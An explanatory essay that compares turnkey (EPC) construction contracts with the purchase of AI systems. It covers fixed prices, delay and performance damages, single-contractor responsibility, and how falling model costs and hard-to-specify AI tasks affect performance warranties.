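# Turnkey Construction Contracts as a Model for Performance Warranties in Buying AI Systems

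## What a turnkey contract promises and how AI systems are sold

Under an engineering, procurement and construction (EPC) contract, one contractor designs a facility, buys the equipment for it, builds it, tests it and hands it over complete. Companies and governments buy power stations, fertiliser works and gas plants this way. EPC contracts are also called turnkey contracts because the buyer "need only turn a key to start operating the facility", as the construction lawyer Damian McNair put it in *EPC Contracts in the process plant sector* (2016). The contractor commits to a price, a completion date and a level of performance, and usually owes money if it misses any of them.

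Whether the buyer of an AI system could obtain the same promise is a somewhat urgent question for public bodies. US federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, according to the federal chief information officer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined 13 of their purchases in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). It found agencies experimenting with many kinds of contract and judged it too soon to tell which would serve them best, whereas the buyer of a power station can start from an established model.

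### The parties, the stages and the three promises

The buyer is the party that pays for the plant, also called the owner, employer or project company in construction contracts. The contractor may be a single firm or a consortium, in which case each member is liable for the whole job. PwC's *Engineering, Procurement and Construction (EPC) contracts in the process plant sector* (2023) describes the other parties usually involved. A supplier sells the plant its feedstock, such as natural gas for a plant that makes ammonia and urea. An operator runs the plant after handover, customers commit in advance to take the product, and lenders provide financing.

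Before signing, the buyer writes a performance specification, which lists what the plant must achieve and leaves the method to the contractor. With too little detail, the buyer does not know what it is getting, and with too much, the contractor can blame the buyer's instructions when something goes wrong. After signing, the contractor completes the design, orders equipment and builds the plant. Once everything is physically in place, known as mechanical completion, the contractor commissions the plant by starting up the parts and then running the whole on feedstock that the buyer provides. Performance tests follow. PwC prefers the buyer to take over only after those tests, though on some projects handover comes first. The contractor must still repair defects for another 12 to 24 months.

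Each promise is enforced differently. The price is a lump sum, so the contractor pays for any overrun and can ask for more only in a few cases, such as when the buyer orders a change. If the plant is late, the contractor owes a set amount for each day of delay. Tests compare the plant's output, product quality and efficiency with guaranteed figures. The contractor pays for a moderate shortfall, and the buyer may reject a plant that falls below a stated minimum.

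Those set amounts are liquidated damages. The parties agree in the contract on a sum, or a rate per day or per unit of shortfall, that the seller owes if the stated breach occurs. The buyer does not have to prove its actual loss.

In a turnkey contract, a guarantee is a promise that a measured quantity, such as daily tonnage, will reach a stated level. The word also means a promise by someone else to pay or perform if the contractor does not. A bank normally gives this second kind of guarantee for 5–15% of the contract price, and the contractor's parent company may guarantee the whole job. A warranty is a broader promise about the quality or condition of the thing sold, and its usual remedy is repair. In a plant contract, the warranty is the contractor's duty to fix defects in the first year or two.

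A cap is the most that the seller can owe. Contractors almost never accept unlimited liability. In a common pattern described by PwC, total liability is capped at 100% of the contract price, with lower limits of perhaps 20% for delay damages, 20% for performance damages and 30% for the two combined. If the formulas in a contract for a $500 million plant produced $100 million in delay damages and $100 million in performance damages, the contractor would owe only $150 million in liquidated damages.

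### Why lenders shaped the contract

Much of this follows from how the plants are financed. Process plants have historically relied on project finance, a loan whose only security is the project itself. The plant's backers set up a company that owns the plant, borrows the money, and repays it from what the plant earns. If the plant earns too little, the lenders have a limited claim on the backers, or none.

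Delay and low output therefore threaten the loan directly. The project company may have promised to supply customers from a certain day, and if the plant is not running, it may have to buy the product on the open market. The law firm Trinity LLP notes in *The FIDIC Silver Book* that such companies generally cannot absorb cost increases beyond the funds already committed to them, and that most have no staff to handle technical problems on site.

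Lenders study the construction contract before they lend. According to PwC, they usually require a fixed price and completion date, output guarantees, liquidated damages for both delay and poor performance, security from the contractor or its parent, high caps on liability, tight limits on the contractor's right to claim more time or money, and "no or limited technology risk". A project with a weaker contract may still go ahead, but its backers must then put in more of their own money.

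The item about technology differs from the rest because it is a condition on the project, which a contractor cannot meet just by agreeing to a contract term. Lenders who insist on it will finance a process with a record in other plants and hesitate over a new one. This matters when adapting EPC practice to other purchases, because its generous guarantees come from projects already screened for novelty. A contractor takes much less risk in guaranteeing the output of a familiar process than that of an untried one.

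AI purchases mostly lack that screening, and they also lack a lender. A benefits office that buys a document-sorting system pays from its budget, so nobody outside the deal withholds money until the contract contains an output guarantee. The buyer has to insist on one itself. This is possible, since large companies that finance plants from their own balance sheets also use EPC contracts for parts of their projects. But those companies are experienced buyers with their own engineers.

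### The Silver Book

The standard form for turnkey contracts is the Silver Book, which FIDIC, the international federation of consulting engineers, published in 1999. A second edition followed in December 2017. FIDIC's older standard construction contracts, which date back to 1957, leave more risk with the buyer. Under the Red Book, the buyer supplies the design and bears the risk of design errors and unforeseeable ground conditions. The Yellow Book makes the contractor responsible for the design but leaves some site and external risks with the buyer. The Silver Book moves nearly all of these risks to the contractor, as the law firm Aceris Law explains in *Understanding Risk Allocation in FIDIC Construction Contracts* (2025). It also has no Engineer, who under the other two forms administers the contract and must act neutrally when deciding claims.

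Contractors disliked the form from the start. FIDIC had accepted a significant number of their European federation's proposals on the drafts (Kennedy, *EIC Contractor's Guide to the FIDIC Conditions of Contract*), but the federation still complained that the finished form departed from FIDIC's traditional philosophy of sharing risk (Baker and Lavers 2020, *Introduction to the FIDIC Suite of Contracts*). The chairman of FIDIC's contracts committee, whom Baker and Lavers quote, replied that the form was a service to buyers who needed more certainty about final cost and time, and accepted that a prudent contractor would charge for the extra risk. Baker and Lavers side with FIDIC because both parties choose the form knowing the risks. Some contractors have since lost heavily on EPC work and now refuse it in certain countries.

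The World Bank's *Request for Proposals Works Engineering, Procurement and Construction/Turnkey* (2025), a template for projects that the bank finances, uses the Silver Book as its general conditions. Parties to privately financed projects seldom sign the Silver Book as printed, though. Trinity LLP reports that parties usually amend it heavily, and the law firm Clifford Chance, in *FIDIC Silver Book 2017* (2018), expected the second edition to need considerable amendment to satisfy lenders, even on smaller deals. FIDIC added liquidated damages for poor performance, arguably the part of most interest to an AI buyer, to its forms only in 2017. Until then, parties to power and process projects had added their own clauses. Anyone who wants to copy the turnkey contract would therefore benefit from studying the contracts that parties negotiate as well as the published form.

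FIDIC also says when not to use the Silver Book. Consulting Engineers South Africa (CESA) reproduces the list on its sales page, *Conditions of Contract for EPC/ Turnkey Projects (Silver Book) Second Edition 2017*. The form is unsuitable if bidders lack the time or information to check the buyer's requirements and work out their designs and risks, or if the buyer intends to supervise the contractor closely. It is also unsuitable for substantial work underground or in places bidders cannot inspect, unless the contract makes special provision for unforeseen conditions.

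All of these have counterparts in AI purchasing. A supplier that bids without seeing the buyer's real documents is much like a contractor that bids to dig in ground it has never surveyed. A buyer who wants to test versions every two weeks and change course wants close control, for which FIDIC would recommend the Yellow Book.

### Three ways of buying AI

Whether a turnkey promise could fit depends a good deal on what the buyer is buying. The UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* distinguish AI built from scratch, AI bought off the shelf and AI added to a system already in use. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Ways to buy AI*, a guide for public purchasers, uses similar categories. For a performance promise, the useful distinction is how far the seller has tailored the AI to one buyer's task.

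A subscription to a general model is at one end of the range of ways AI systems are sold. The buyer pays for access to a model that its developer (the company that trains and serves it) offers to everyone, and the buyer decides how to use it. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of the whole US government, reported agreements of this kind with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Because the developer is not selling the model for a particular task, it would be odd to ask it to guarantee the accuracy of one agency's claims processing, much as a gas company does not guarantee the output of the plants that burn its gas.

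Buying a product with AI built in is closer to a turnkey contract, because the seller knows the task and sells the same solution to many customers. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, bought a licence for facial matching software at a firm fixed price, partly to check travellers' identities at airports. But some products include AI that the buyer didn't ask for. When the General Services Administration acquired software for tracking building maintenance, the vendor included a chatbot that the requirements hadn't called for. GAO warns that buyers face a greater risk of unexpected costs and declining reliability when AI is included this way, without contract terms written for it. Without such terms, it is also hard to hold the seller to a level of performance.

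The remaining way is to commission a system that the seller builds or adapts for one buyer. The Department of Veterans Affairs did this when it wanted AI to find signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey responses. It looked through the government's catalogues and then awarded a new contract to one vendor. The AI supplier, meaning the firm that sells the system to the buyer, may build on another company's model.

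This purchase most resembles buying a plant, because it has one buyer, a defined purpose, a seller who designs to meet it, and a delivery at which the parties could run a test. Buyers of ordinary software already use language close to that of plant construction. A tender that Kenya's State Department for Medical Services issued in May 2026, *Supply, delivery, installation & commissioning of NQCL's 40-User Laboratory Information Management System*, uses a form for the "design, supply and installation" of information systems in a project with World Bank finance. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency, has a standard bidding document for the same sort of purchase, *Procurement of Supply and Installation of Information Systems* (2025). These documents are a limited precedent for AI systems, because a laboratory records system mostly does things that its buyer can list in advance.

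AI purchases also resemble turnkey projects less in their contracts than in the thing bought. According to the Open Contracting Partnership, a public body that commissions a custom system is paying for developers' services and time, which is nearly the opposite of paying a lump sum for a finished result. Under US federal rules, an agency may use a firm fixed price when its requirements are reasonably definite, but otherwise it may have to reimburse the vendor's costs. A fixed price is therefore often hardest to agree for custom systems, the AI purchases most like a plant. Off-the-shelf AI, which the Open Contracting Partnership hears is currently the most common choice in the public sector, has a clear price but is tailored little to the task.

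Handover is also hard to apply to AI contracts. Most of the contracts that GAO reviewed were for services, in which the vendor keeps supplying the AI's capabilities and outputs. Officials who ran some of the most sophisticated systems thought that the quality of the vendor's service affected results more than the quality of the algorithms. An AI supplier may stay for the life of the system, whereas a plant contractor eventually leaves the site, and the AI model may change during that time.

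### Specification and verification

Applying the turnkey contract to an AI system, even one built for a single buyer, raises two difficulties. The first is specifying the performance that the seller promises. A urea plant has few tasks, and engineers on both sides can agree on what "tonnes per day" means. A language model accepts almost any request in ordinary words, and the request may be ambiguous. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, see the lack of clear specifications as a main obstacle to making work with language models a proper engineering discipline. A clause that promises "accurate answers" leaves open which questions it covers and what counts as accurate. Inputs are also hard to specify. PwC reports that even in process plants, the feedstock specification is a common source of dispute when a plant fails its tests, and an AI system's inputs are whatever its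 users type or upload.

The other difficulty is verifying that the system performs as promised. Meters can record tonnage, but somebody often has to read a document to find out whether an AI system classified it correctly, and two readers may disagree. When the volume of work is large, the buyer can check only a sample. A result can also become outdated, because a model may grow less reliable as conditions change (model drift).

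Officials at all five agencies in GAO's review named both defining requirements and testing as problem areas. Both problems arose when the Federal Emergency Management Agency bought an AI tool to help communities plan for natural hazards. A new contract would have taken too long, so staff used an existing one, whose terms did not let them require the vendor to test the system after the award.

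## Fixed price and a single responsible contractor

The contractor has to price whatever the buyer has described, so a vague specification causes trouble long before anyone tests the plant. The contractor pays for any overrun and keeps the saving if the work costs less than expected. The buyer gives up the chance of a cheaper plant in exchange for a fixed price that it can show to a lender or a budget committee.

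### Contingency and variations

Contractors charge for taking this risk. They estimate the cost of the work and add overhead, profit and a contingency allowance for things that might go wrong. According to *Building the new*, an article by the law firm White & Case on procuring large energy projects, these additions can be significantly higher under a fixed price than when the buyer carries more of the risk.

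*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical fixed-price contract. With the figures scaled down, the contractor could do the job for $100 if nothing went wrong. It expects to spend $130 and wants an 8% profit on that, so it asks for $140.40. It earns 40% if nothing goes wrong and loses about 12% if the job costs $160. A buyer who learns of the 40% profit may feel that it overpaid, but it would have paid the same $140.40 if the job had cost $160.

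After signing, the contractor can still charge for changes the buyer orders, known as variations or change orders. If the buyer is late in handing over the site or supplying feedstock, the contractor can usually also claim extra time and the cost of waiting.

*Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2003) describes how American building contracts handle changes to the work. The buyer, contractor and architect bargain over the change, then sign an amendment that sets out the new work, the payment and any extra time. If they can't agree, many contracts allow the architect to order the work anyway and set a payment based on the contractor's reasonable expenses. Such an order tends to spoil the working relationship, so the parties have good reason to bargain, but the bargaining is often bitter too, with the buyer suspecting poor workmanship and the contractor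 blaming poor planning.

Such changes are common. Bajari and colleagues reproduce figures that Hester, Kuprenas and Chang compiled in 1991 from earlier studies. Changes added at least 5% to the price of about a fifth of the projects in one study and more than half in another. Defective plans and specifications caused 39–56% of changes in five of the six studies that looked at causes.

In ordinary building work, the buyer's architect typically draws the plans, so the buyer pays for errors in them. An EPC contractor draws its own plans and corrects them at its own expense, which removes a large source of variations. But the buyer still writes the performance specification. If the specification leaves out a product grade that the buyer's customers require, or describes the feedstock wrongly, the contractor can treat the correction as a variation. By then the buyer has no competing bids to compare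 with the contractor's quote.

Bidders also know this. If one contractor notices a flaw in the plans that will lead to a change worth $1 million in profit, and its rivals miss it, that contractor can bid lower, win the job and make up the difference on the change. The buyer would want to know about the flaw before signing, but competitive bidding for a fixed price gives the contractor a reason to keep quiet.

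### When the buyer should pay the contractor's costs instead

The main alternative to a fixed-price contract is a cost-plus contract, under which the buyer reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fee. *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) models the choice between the two and concludes that cost-plus is preferable for more complex projects.

The simplified version that Bajari and colleagues published two years later is easier to follow. The buyer makes two decisions. It decides how completely to specify the project, where τ is the probability that the specification covers everything that comes up. It also chooses a form of payment, y, which is 0 for a fixed price and 1 for cost-plus. Leaving aside the number of bidders, its expected payoff is

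u = τv + (1 − τ)v(y) − c(y) − d(τ, T)

Here v is the value of the project if the specification turns out to be complete, v(y) is its value if somebody has to change the specification, c(y) is the cost of building, and d(τ, T) is the cost of writing the specification for a project of complexity T.

A contractor on a fixed price tries harder to save money, so c(0) is lower than c(1). But if a change becomes necessary, the parties have to renegotiate the fixed price, and some of the project's value is lost in the haggling. On cost-plus, the contractor does the new work and bills for it, so v(1) is higher than v(0). For a given specification, the fixed price is therefore better when

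(1 − τ)[v(1) − v(0)] < c(1) − c(0)

The buyer should choose a fixed price only if the saving in building cost is greater than the probability of a change multiplied by the extra loss from haggling. If a fixed price saves $1 million and haggling would lose $4 million, the chance of a change must be below 25%.

The buyer can reduce the chance of a change by writing a better specification, but each improvement costs more on a complex project than on a simple one. The buyer of a complex project therefore stops improving the specification sooner, leaves more gaps in it and has more to gain from a cost-plus contract.

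The evidence for the theory is fairly indirect. Bajari and colleagues looked at about 4,100 private building projects in Northern California from 1995 to 2000. Larger projects and those with more kinds of work were more likely to go to a contractor the buyer chose and negotiated with. This fits the theory because negotiated contracts are mostly cost-plus, but the data didn't include the form of payment. They also didn't include how the projects turned out, so the study can't show that the buyers chose well.

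There is better evidence that changes are expensive. Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014) estimated in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* that adapting highway paving contracts after signing accounted for 7.5–14% of the winning bid. De Silva, Dunne and colleagues, in a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, found a smaller effect in Texas, where changes raised bidders' costs by 4–6%, and by only about 1% after the state sharply cut its spending on change orders. Buyers thus pay for an incomplete specification partly through higher bids, before anyone asks for a change.

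The model seems to imply that buyers should avoid fixed prices for power stations and chemical works, which are about as complex as construction gets. One reason buyers use them anyway is that, unlike the buyer in the model, they may care about more than their average payoff. A project company with a large loan and no spare cash cares much more about the worst outcomes, and will pay above the average cost to avoid them. A public agency with a fixed annual budget is in a somewhat similar position.

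### The losses

In the 1960s, General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete nuclear plants to American utilities at fixed prices. Navigant Consulting found in 2013 that the two companies had to absorb more than $1 billion in construction costs on 13 early plants (cited in Wamsted 2017, *Do You Hear That?*). For the first of these, Oyster Creek in New Jersey, General Electric simply picked a price that would undercut a fossil fuel plant, and it ended up paying almost half the cost of the project. By the late 1970s, virtually every reactor supplier refused to offer a fixed price, according to Charles Huston, an expert witness for the utility Georgia Power.

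General Electric lost money on Oyster Creek as much because the price was too low as because it was fixed. The company wanted to open a market and accepted a price unrelated to its costs. Under a cost-plus contract, the utility would have borne the loss and might have built something else.

Westinghouse returned to fixed prices in 2008, for most of the work on two AP1000 reactors at Vogtle in Georgia. Nobody had built an AP1000 in the United States, and Westinghouse had completed almost none of the detailed drawings when it signed. For years the contract largely shielded Georgia Power from the rising cost. But the contractors claimed an extra $58 million for excavation, which also had a fixed price, saying the buyers had given them incorrect and incomplete information about the site. The buyers paid half and the contractors sued for the rest. A wider settlement in 2015 added $350 million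 to Georgia Power's costs. After Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in March 2017, the fixed price protected the buyers only to the extent that they could recover money from Westinghouse and its parent, Toshiba.

Olkiluoto 3 in Finland had a similar outcome. Areva and Siemens sold it as a turnkey plant for about €3 billion, with opening planned for 2009. Areva estimated in 2012 that it would cost €8.5 billion, and regular production began only in 2023.

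A good part of the delay at Vogtle probably came from building a new design for the first time, which would have been slow under any contract. The AP1000s in China offer a useful comparison because state-owned companies there do most of the work themselves. *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience* (Spangler, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that the first Chinese plants took almost as long as Vogtle. In the second Chinese series, the average time from first concrete to each construction milestone fell by 48%. The fixed price determined who paid for the delay at Vogtle. Westinghouse agreed to that price before finishing the drawings, so it had little idea how much a delay could cost.

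Fixed prices also hurt firms that build more ordinary things. In August 2019 the Canadian contractor SNC-Lavalin announced a quarterly loss of $1.6 billion and said it would stop bidding for lump-sum turnkey projects. Its interim chief executive called fixed-price contracts the "root cause" of its problems. *After Bottom-Line Hits, More Firms Exit Fixed-Price Work*, a report on that summer's results in the trade magazine ENR, describes similar retreats by two American firms. Fluor had taken a $714 million charge, and Granite had lost $97.8 million in a quarter when it took charges on four fixed-price projects, each worth over $1 billion.

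Executives who have just reported a loss would rather blame the form of contract than their own bids, but an outside analyst at the rating agency Fitch gave a similar diagnosis. He said many contractors complained that governments and investors were pushing too many risks onto them, and argued that each risk should go to the party best able to manage it. Buyers suffered too. When SNC-Lavalin withdrew from a $500 million tunnel project in Montreal months before work was due to start, Quebec learned it might have to pay a foreign bidder substantially more.

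Two later insolvencies are weaker evidence against fixed prices. Zachry Holdings, one of three contractors on the $10 billion Golden Pass gas export plant in Texas, filed for bankruptcy protection in May 2024. *Golden Pass LNG Contractor Zachry Holdings Files for Chapter 11*, in the petroleum engineering journal JPT, reports that the company blamed the pandemic and then international events. A fixed price can make a contractor pay for such shocks, but it doesn't cause them. The British firm Petrofac applied for administration in 2025 after the grid operator TenneT ended Petrofac's part of a Dutch offshore wind programme for failing to meet its obligations. Petrofac's immediate problem was the loss of future work, because it was already restructuring its debts and the plan depended on that contract (JPT's *Petrofac Files for Administration After Contract Termination*).

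Contractors also still accept fixed prices for work they know. White & Case quote an executive at the energy company INPEX who says large buyers in the Middle East still get them, while turnkey deals are rarer in Australia. Even Fluor, while giving up lump-sum work for governments, kept bidding for fixed-price energy and chemical projects where it had few rivals and could identify a measurable advantage over them. Under roughly these conditions, a contractor can estimate its costs and charge enough to cover them.

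### Who causes an overrun and who pays for it

A contractor can also lose money on a fixed-price contract because of somebody else's mistake. If a reactor designer issues a faulty drawing, the equipment maker sends it back, the part arrives late and the building crew waits. The delay raises costs for the equipment maker and the building crew, even though the designer caused it.

Forsyth and colleagues, in a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), modelled this using American reactor costs from 1987. They compared a well-run project with a typical one, which took 26 months longer and cost $1.31 billion more, including interest. They estimated who caused the extra cost and who received it as payment. Designers and managers caused 40.6% of it, building subcontractors 26.1%, the regulator 22.2% and equipment suppliers 11.2%. Lenders caused none but received 18.2% of it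 as extra interest. Because the regulator received nothing, the other parties necessarily received more in total than they had caused.

The effect on profits depends on the contract. In each version, a party earns 8% if its costs overrun by 30%. Under the fixed price, the party pays for any further overrun itself. Under the performance-based contract, its profit margin shrinks as costs rise, reaching zero at a 60% overrun. Under cost-plus, it always earns 8%. The table gives the change in each party's profit when the contract counts all overruns in that party's costs, rather than only those the party caused.

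| Party | Fixed price | Performance-based | Cost-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building subcontractors | −$61 million | −$11 million | +$5 million |
| Equipment suppliers | −$22 million | −$6 million | +$2 million |
| Designers and managers | +$30 million | $0 | −$2 million |

Under the fixed price, the subcontractors lose $61 million because of other people's failures, while the designers gain $30 million despite causing the most trouble. Forsyth and colleagues expect lawsuits to follow. A cost-plus contract almost eliminates both this unfairness and the incentive to keep costs down.

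The figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If the subcontractors are of medium rather than medium-high skill, they cause 38.2% of the overrun but bear only 30.7% of it, so they gain from the mismatch instead of losing. The more robust result is that some mismatch is almost unavoidable when several parties hold separate contracts.

A buyer can sometimes step in when one contractor's delay holds up another. At Heathrow's Terminal 5, the concrete contractor was late and was delaying the steel contractor, which had a fixed price. The airport's owner moved the steel contractor to a contract that reimbursed its costs and paid extra profit for meeting milestones. The concrete contractor then added workers, and the steel contractor rearranged its work around the delay. To do this, the owner had to understand the site well enough to see the dispute coming.

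### One contractor answers for everything

A turnkey buyer avoids most of this by dealing with one contractor. If a faulty drawing delays a pump, the contractor has to resolve it with its designer and supplier. The buyer has the same claim whoever was at fault, and only has to prove that the plant was late or did not perform as promised.

The dispute still happens, and the contractor's price includes the cost of handling it. The arrangement may not make plants cheaper, either. Makovšek and Bridge, in *Procurement Choices and Infrastructure Costs*, found it unclear whether contracts that combine design and construction outperform traditional separate contracts on anything but speed. The US Energy Information Administration studied 67 American reactors and found that capital costs were 35% lower when the utility managed construction itself. An earlier study of 46 reactors suggested the opposite,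 but the utility had designed and built only six of them. A buyer with its own engineers may do better by managing several contractors, but this is hardly feasible for a buyer without them, such as a new project company.

The buyer keeps this advantage when the contractor is a consortium, because the members are jointly and severally liable. The buyer can claim its whole loss from any member, and the members settle their shares among themselves. If one member fails, the others must finish its work or pay for someone else to do it.

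Joint liability matters most when a contractor becomes insolvent. When Zachry sought to leave Golden Pass, the project was about 75% complete, and the other two contractors, Chiyoda and CB&I, began talks with the buyer about finishing it. On the Dutch wind programme, TenneT ended only Petrofac's portion and looked for a new partner for the remaining contractor, Hitachi Energy, itself. Joint liability saves the buyer from that search if the remaining contractors are strong enough to take on the extra work.

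Another gap appears when the contractor doesn't own the technology. Many process plants run on a licensed process, such as a patented method of making urea, whose owner supplies the basic design for a fee. If the finished plant makes too little urea, the fault may lie in the process or in how the contractor built the plant around it. A contractor that gives a technology wrap guarantees the output of the whole plant, including the part it licensed rather than designed.

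The contractor will then want a matching guarantee from the process owner, but it seldom gets one as large. Suppose a $500 million plant carries performance damages of up to $100 million, while the process owner charges a $10 million fee and limits its liability to that fee. If the process fails badly enough to trigger the full damages, the contractor can recover $10 million and must pay the other $90 million itself. It can add a contingency to its price, or refuse to guarantee a process that hasn't run elsewhere. This is another reason lenders' dislike of new technology makes turnkey guarantees easier to obtain.

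The buyer could instead contract separately with the process owner and the builder. The builder would then promise only to follow the design, and the buyer would have to work out which of them was responsible for a failure. Work can also be missed at the boundaries between parts of a project. An INPEX executive quoted by White & Case gives the example of a pipe that runs between two parts and turns out to need more equipment, which nobody has included in their price.

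### The AI supplier and the model developer

An AI supplier that builds on another company's model is in much the same position as a contractor using a licensed process. The supplier designs the software around the model, writes the model's instructions, connects it to the buyer's records and may employ people to check doubtful results. The developer provides the model, which does the reading.

If anything, the buyer of an AI system has more reason to want one responsible party than the buyer of a urea plant. When the system puts a letter in the wrong category, the cause may be a poor scan, a badly written instruction, a weakness in the model or a category the buyer never defined clearly. An agency's staff can rarely tell which. They don't need to if the supplier guarantees the final result, except where the agency itself supplied bad documents or ambiguous categories.

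The supplier then carries a risk that the developer's terms may disclaim. Suppose a supplier charges $1 million, pays the developer $100,000 of that to use its model, and agrees to performance damages of up to 20% of the price. If the developer promises nothing about accuracy, a model that does the task poorly could cost the supplier $200,000, with no claim against anyone. The developer resembles the regulator in the MIT model, who causes part of the overrun but bears none of it.

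This responsibility may be more than a supplier can reasonably take on, because in one respect its position is worse than a plant contractor's. A licensed process does not change once the plant is running, but a developer may update or withdraw a model during the contract, sometimes without telling the supplier. A small supplier also has little chance of negotiating special terms with a developer that serves millions of customers.

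But the supplier can do things that a plant contractor can't. Before it bids, it can test several models on a sample of the buyer's real documents at very little cost. If a model gets worse or disappears, the supplier can switch to another far more easily than a contractor can replace the process in a finished chemical works. It can also send difficult cases to a person. The supplier should therefore usually be responsible for choosing and replacing the model under Fitch's test of who can best manage the risk, even though it has no control over what the developer does.

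The buyer benefits only if the supplier is free to choose the model and able to pay what it owes under its guarantee. US agencies already have government-wide agreements with several developers, and an agency might want its supplier to use one of those developers' models to save money. If the agency insists, the supplier can fairly argue that the model is now the agency's responsibility, just as a plant contractor would if the buyer had picked the process. A guarantee from a small firm with few assets gives the buyer little protection unless a bank or parent company backs it.

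A developer that sells the complete system itself has no gap between the two sets of terms, but it is also responsible for the rest of the job. At Vogtle, for example, Westinghouse designed the reactor and then became responsible for the construction too.

### Fixing the price of an AI system

Bajari and Tadelis's trade-off gives a rough guide to which AI systems suit a fixed price. An agency that wants incoming letters sorted into 20 existing categories can describe the job and supply thousands of past examples. It will need few changes, and can agree in advance what the supplier may charge for adding a category. An agency that wants an assistant to help caseworkers with whatever they ask can't describe the job nearly as well. Its staff will probably discover what they want by using early versions, and under a fixed price each discovery will require a variation to the contract.

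The buyer can improve the specification by paying for a trial first. The buyer would pay for the trial on a cost-plus basis or with a small fixed sum, and the two sides would set the fixed price for the full system after seeing how the software handled real documents. At Vogtle, by contrast, Westinghouse named a price before it had the drawings.

The cost of the model itself is harder to deal with because it is falling, while construction costs rise. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Emberson and Roodman (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or roughly 13-fold a year. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) repeats one of their examples in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model answered 75%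 of a set of hard science questions correctly for about $0.30 per question. By mid-2026, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 per question.

Suppose a supplier spends $100,000 on the model in the first year of a three-year contract and sets its price assuming that the annual cost will stay the same. The buyer pays $300,000 for the model over the term. If the cost of the same performance falls 13-fold a year, and the supplier switches each year to the cheapest model that provides it, the supplier spends about $7,700 in the second year and $600 in the third. It spends around $108,000 in total, so the buyer has overpaid by $192,000, or 64% of what it paid for the model.

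A 13-fold fall may be too much to expect on a particular task. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out that the figure tracks the price of the cheapest model that reaches a set score, not the average price customers pay. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also cites an earlier estimate of a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.23-fold on another. But the overpayment doesn't depend much on the exact rate, since even at 3.23-fold the supplier spends only about $141,000 of the buyer's $300,000.

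The share of the price that goes on the model matters more. If it is a fifth and the rest pays for people, the buyer overpays by about 13% of the contract price even with the 13-fold fall. Officials interviewed by GAO rated the vendor's service above its algorithms, which suggests that people could well be the larger part. Competition should also help, because suppliers read the same price reports as everyone else, and a bidder who expects its costs to fall can offer less to win the contract. The bidder will probably still include some contingency in case costs fall more slowly.

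Fixing the price also encourages the supplier to switch to cheaper models, because the supplier keeps the savings. This is useful if quality holds up, but a cheaper model may perform worse. Bajari and colleagues list common beliefs about construction contracts, including that fixed prices give contractors less incentive to provide quality. A buyer that fixes the price therefore needs a performance guarantee that lasts as long as the payments do.

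A shorter contract is the simplest way to avoid overpaying, although the buyer then pays for bidding and setup more often. The parties could also reset the model's part of the price each year, or share the savings. Or they could fix the price of building and running the system and reimburse the model's cost separately, up to a ceiling. White & Case describe energy projects that combine fixed and reimbursed payments in this way, and warn that each side will want the other to bear the costs. An AI supplier that receives a fixed fee for staff but is reimbursed for the model could run every document through the model three times to save on human checking. The buyer would do better to reimburse a set amount per document and reduce it as models get cheaper.

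## Delivery dates and damages for delay

A contractor working for a fixed price can still move its best crews to a more urgent job elsewhere while the buyer loses sales. An EPC contract therefore sets a completion date and the damages the contractor owes for each day it is late.

### The completion date and the daily rate

The completion date is either a calendar date or a fixed number of days after work starts. The contract also has to define completion. McNair points out that if handover comes after the performance tests, delay damages keep accruing while the contractor repairs a plant that failed them. If the buyer takes over earlier and runs the tests itself, the contractor can blame the buyer for a bad result, and even a baseless accusation is expensive to disprove.

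The parties estimate the daily rate before they sign. For a $500 million plant, a day's delay might add $30,000 in financing charges and $20,000 for supervision and insurance. The buyer might also lose $350,000 in revenue, net of the feedstock it didn't have to buy. The rate would then be $400,000 a day. The financing charges should include only those the delay adds. The buyer would have paid its ordinary interest out of the lost revenue, so including that interest would count the same loss twice. Courts may refuse to enforce a rate that amounts to a penalty.

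If the contract limits delay damages to 20% of the price, this contractor reaches the limit of $100 million after 250 days. After that, it owes no more damages for delay, though it still has to pay its workers. McNair advises buyers to keep a right to accept an underperforming plant and collect performance damages for the shortfall. Without that right, a buyer could end up with neither a plant nor daily payments. The buyer can also terminate the contract and hire someone else to finish.

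### Extensions of time and notice

The contractor can get a later completion date if the buyer delays it, suspends the work or orders a variation, and usually also for events outside both parties' control, such as a war (force majeure). The event has to affect the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines when the whole job finishes. If the buyer approves the canteen drawings two weeks late while the main compressor is still at sea, the contractor gets no extension, because the plant would not have opened any sooner even if the buyer had approved them on time.

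The contractor must also tell the buyer about the problem promptly, while there may still be time to fix it. The Silver Book clause reproduced in i-law's *Dispute Board Provisions Under the FIDIC Silver Book* gives the contractor 28 days from when it knew, or should have known, of the event. McNair recommends making notice a condition of any extension.

Software contracts have similar rules, and a buyer who doesn't follow them can lose delay payments. In 2012 the Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), which issues criminal record checks in the UK, hired Tata Consultancy Services to replace its paper-based system. If Tata missed a milestone through its own fault, DBS had to promptly issue a report explaining what was wrong, and could "then" demand daily payments. DBS issued no such reports, so the trial judge held that it had lost £1.592 million in delay payments. The Court of Appeal agreed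 in *Disclosure and Barring Service v Tata Consultancy Services Limited* (2025).

Tata had also missed the deadline for a report due within five working days of notifying a delay. The judge excused this because both sides had behaved as though the deadline no longer applied. Tata's claim of about £110 million for delay still mostly failed. Tata had to show that it would have met each milestone if DBS had not held it up, and the judge accepted this for only three months of the delay. He awarded Tata £2.4 million for those three months and for work DBS had wrongly taken away, according to *Judgment in delay case* by Bristows, the law firm that acted for DBS.

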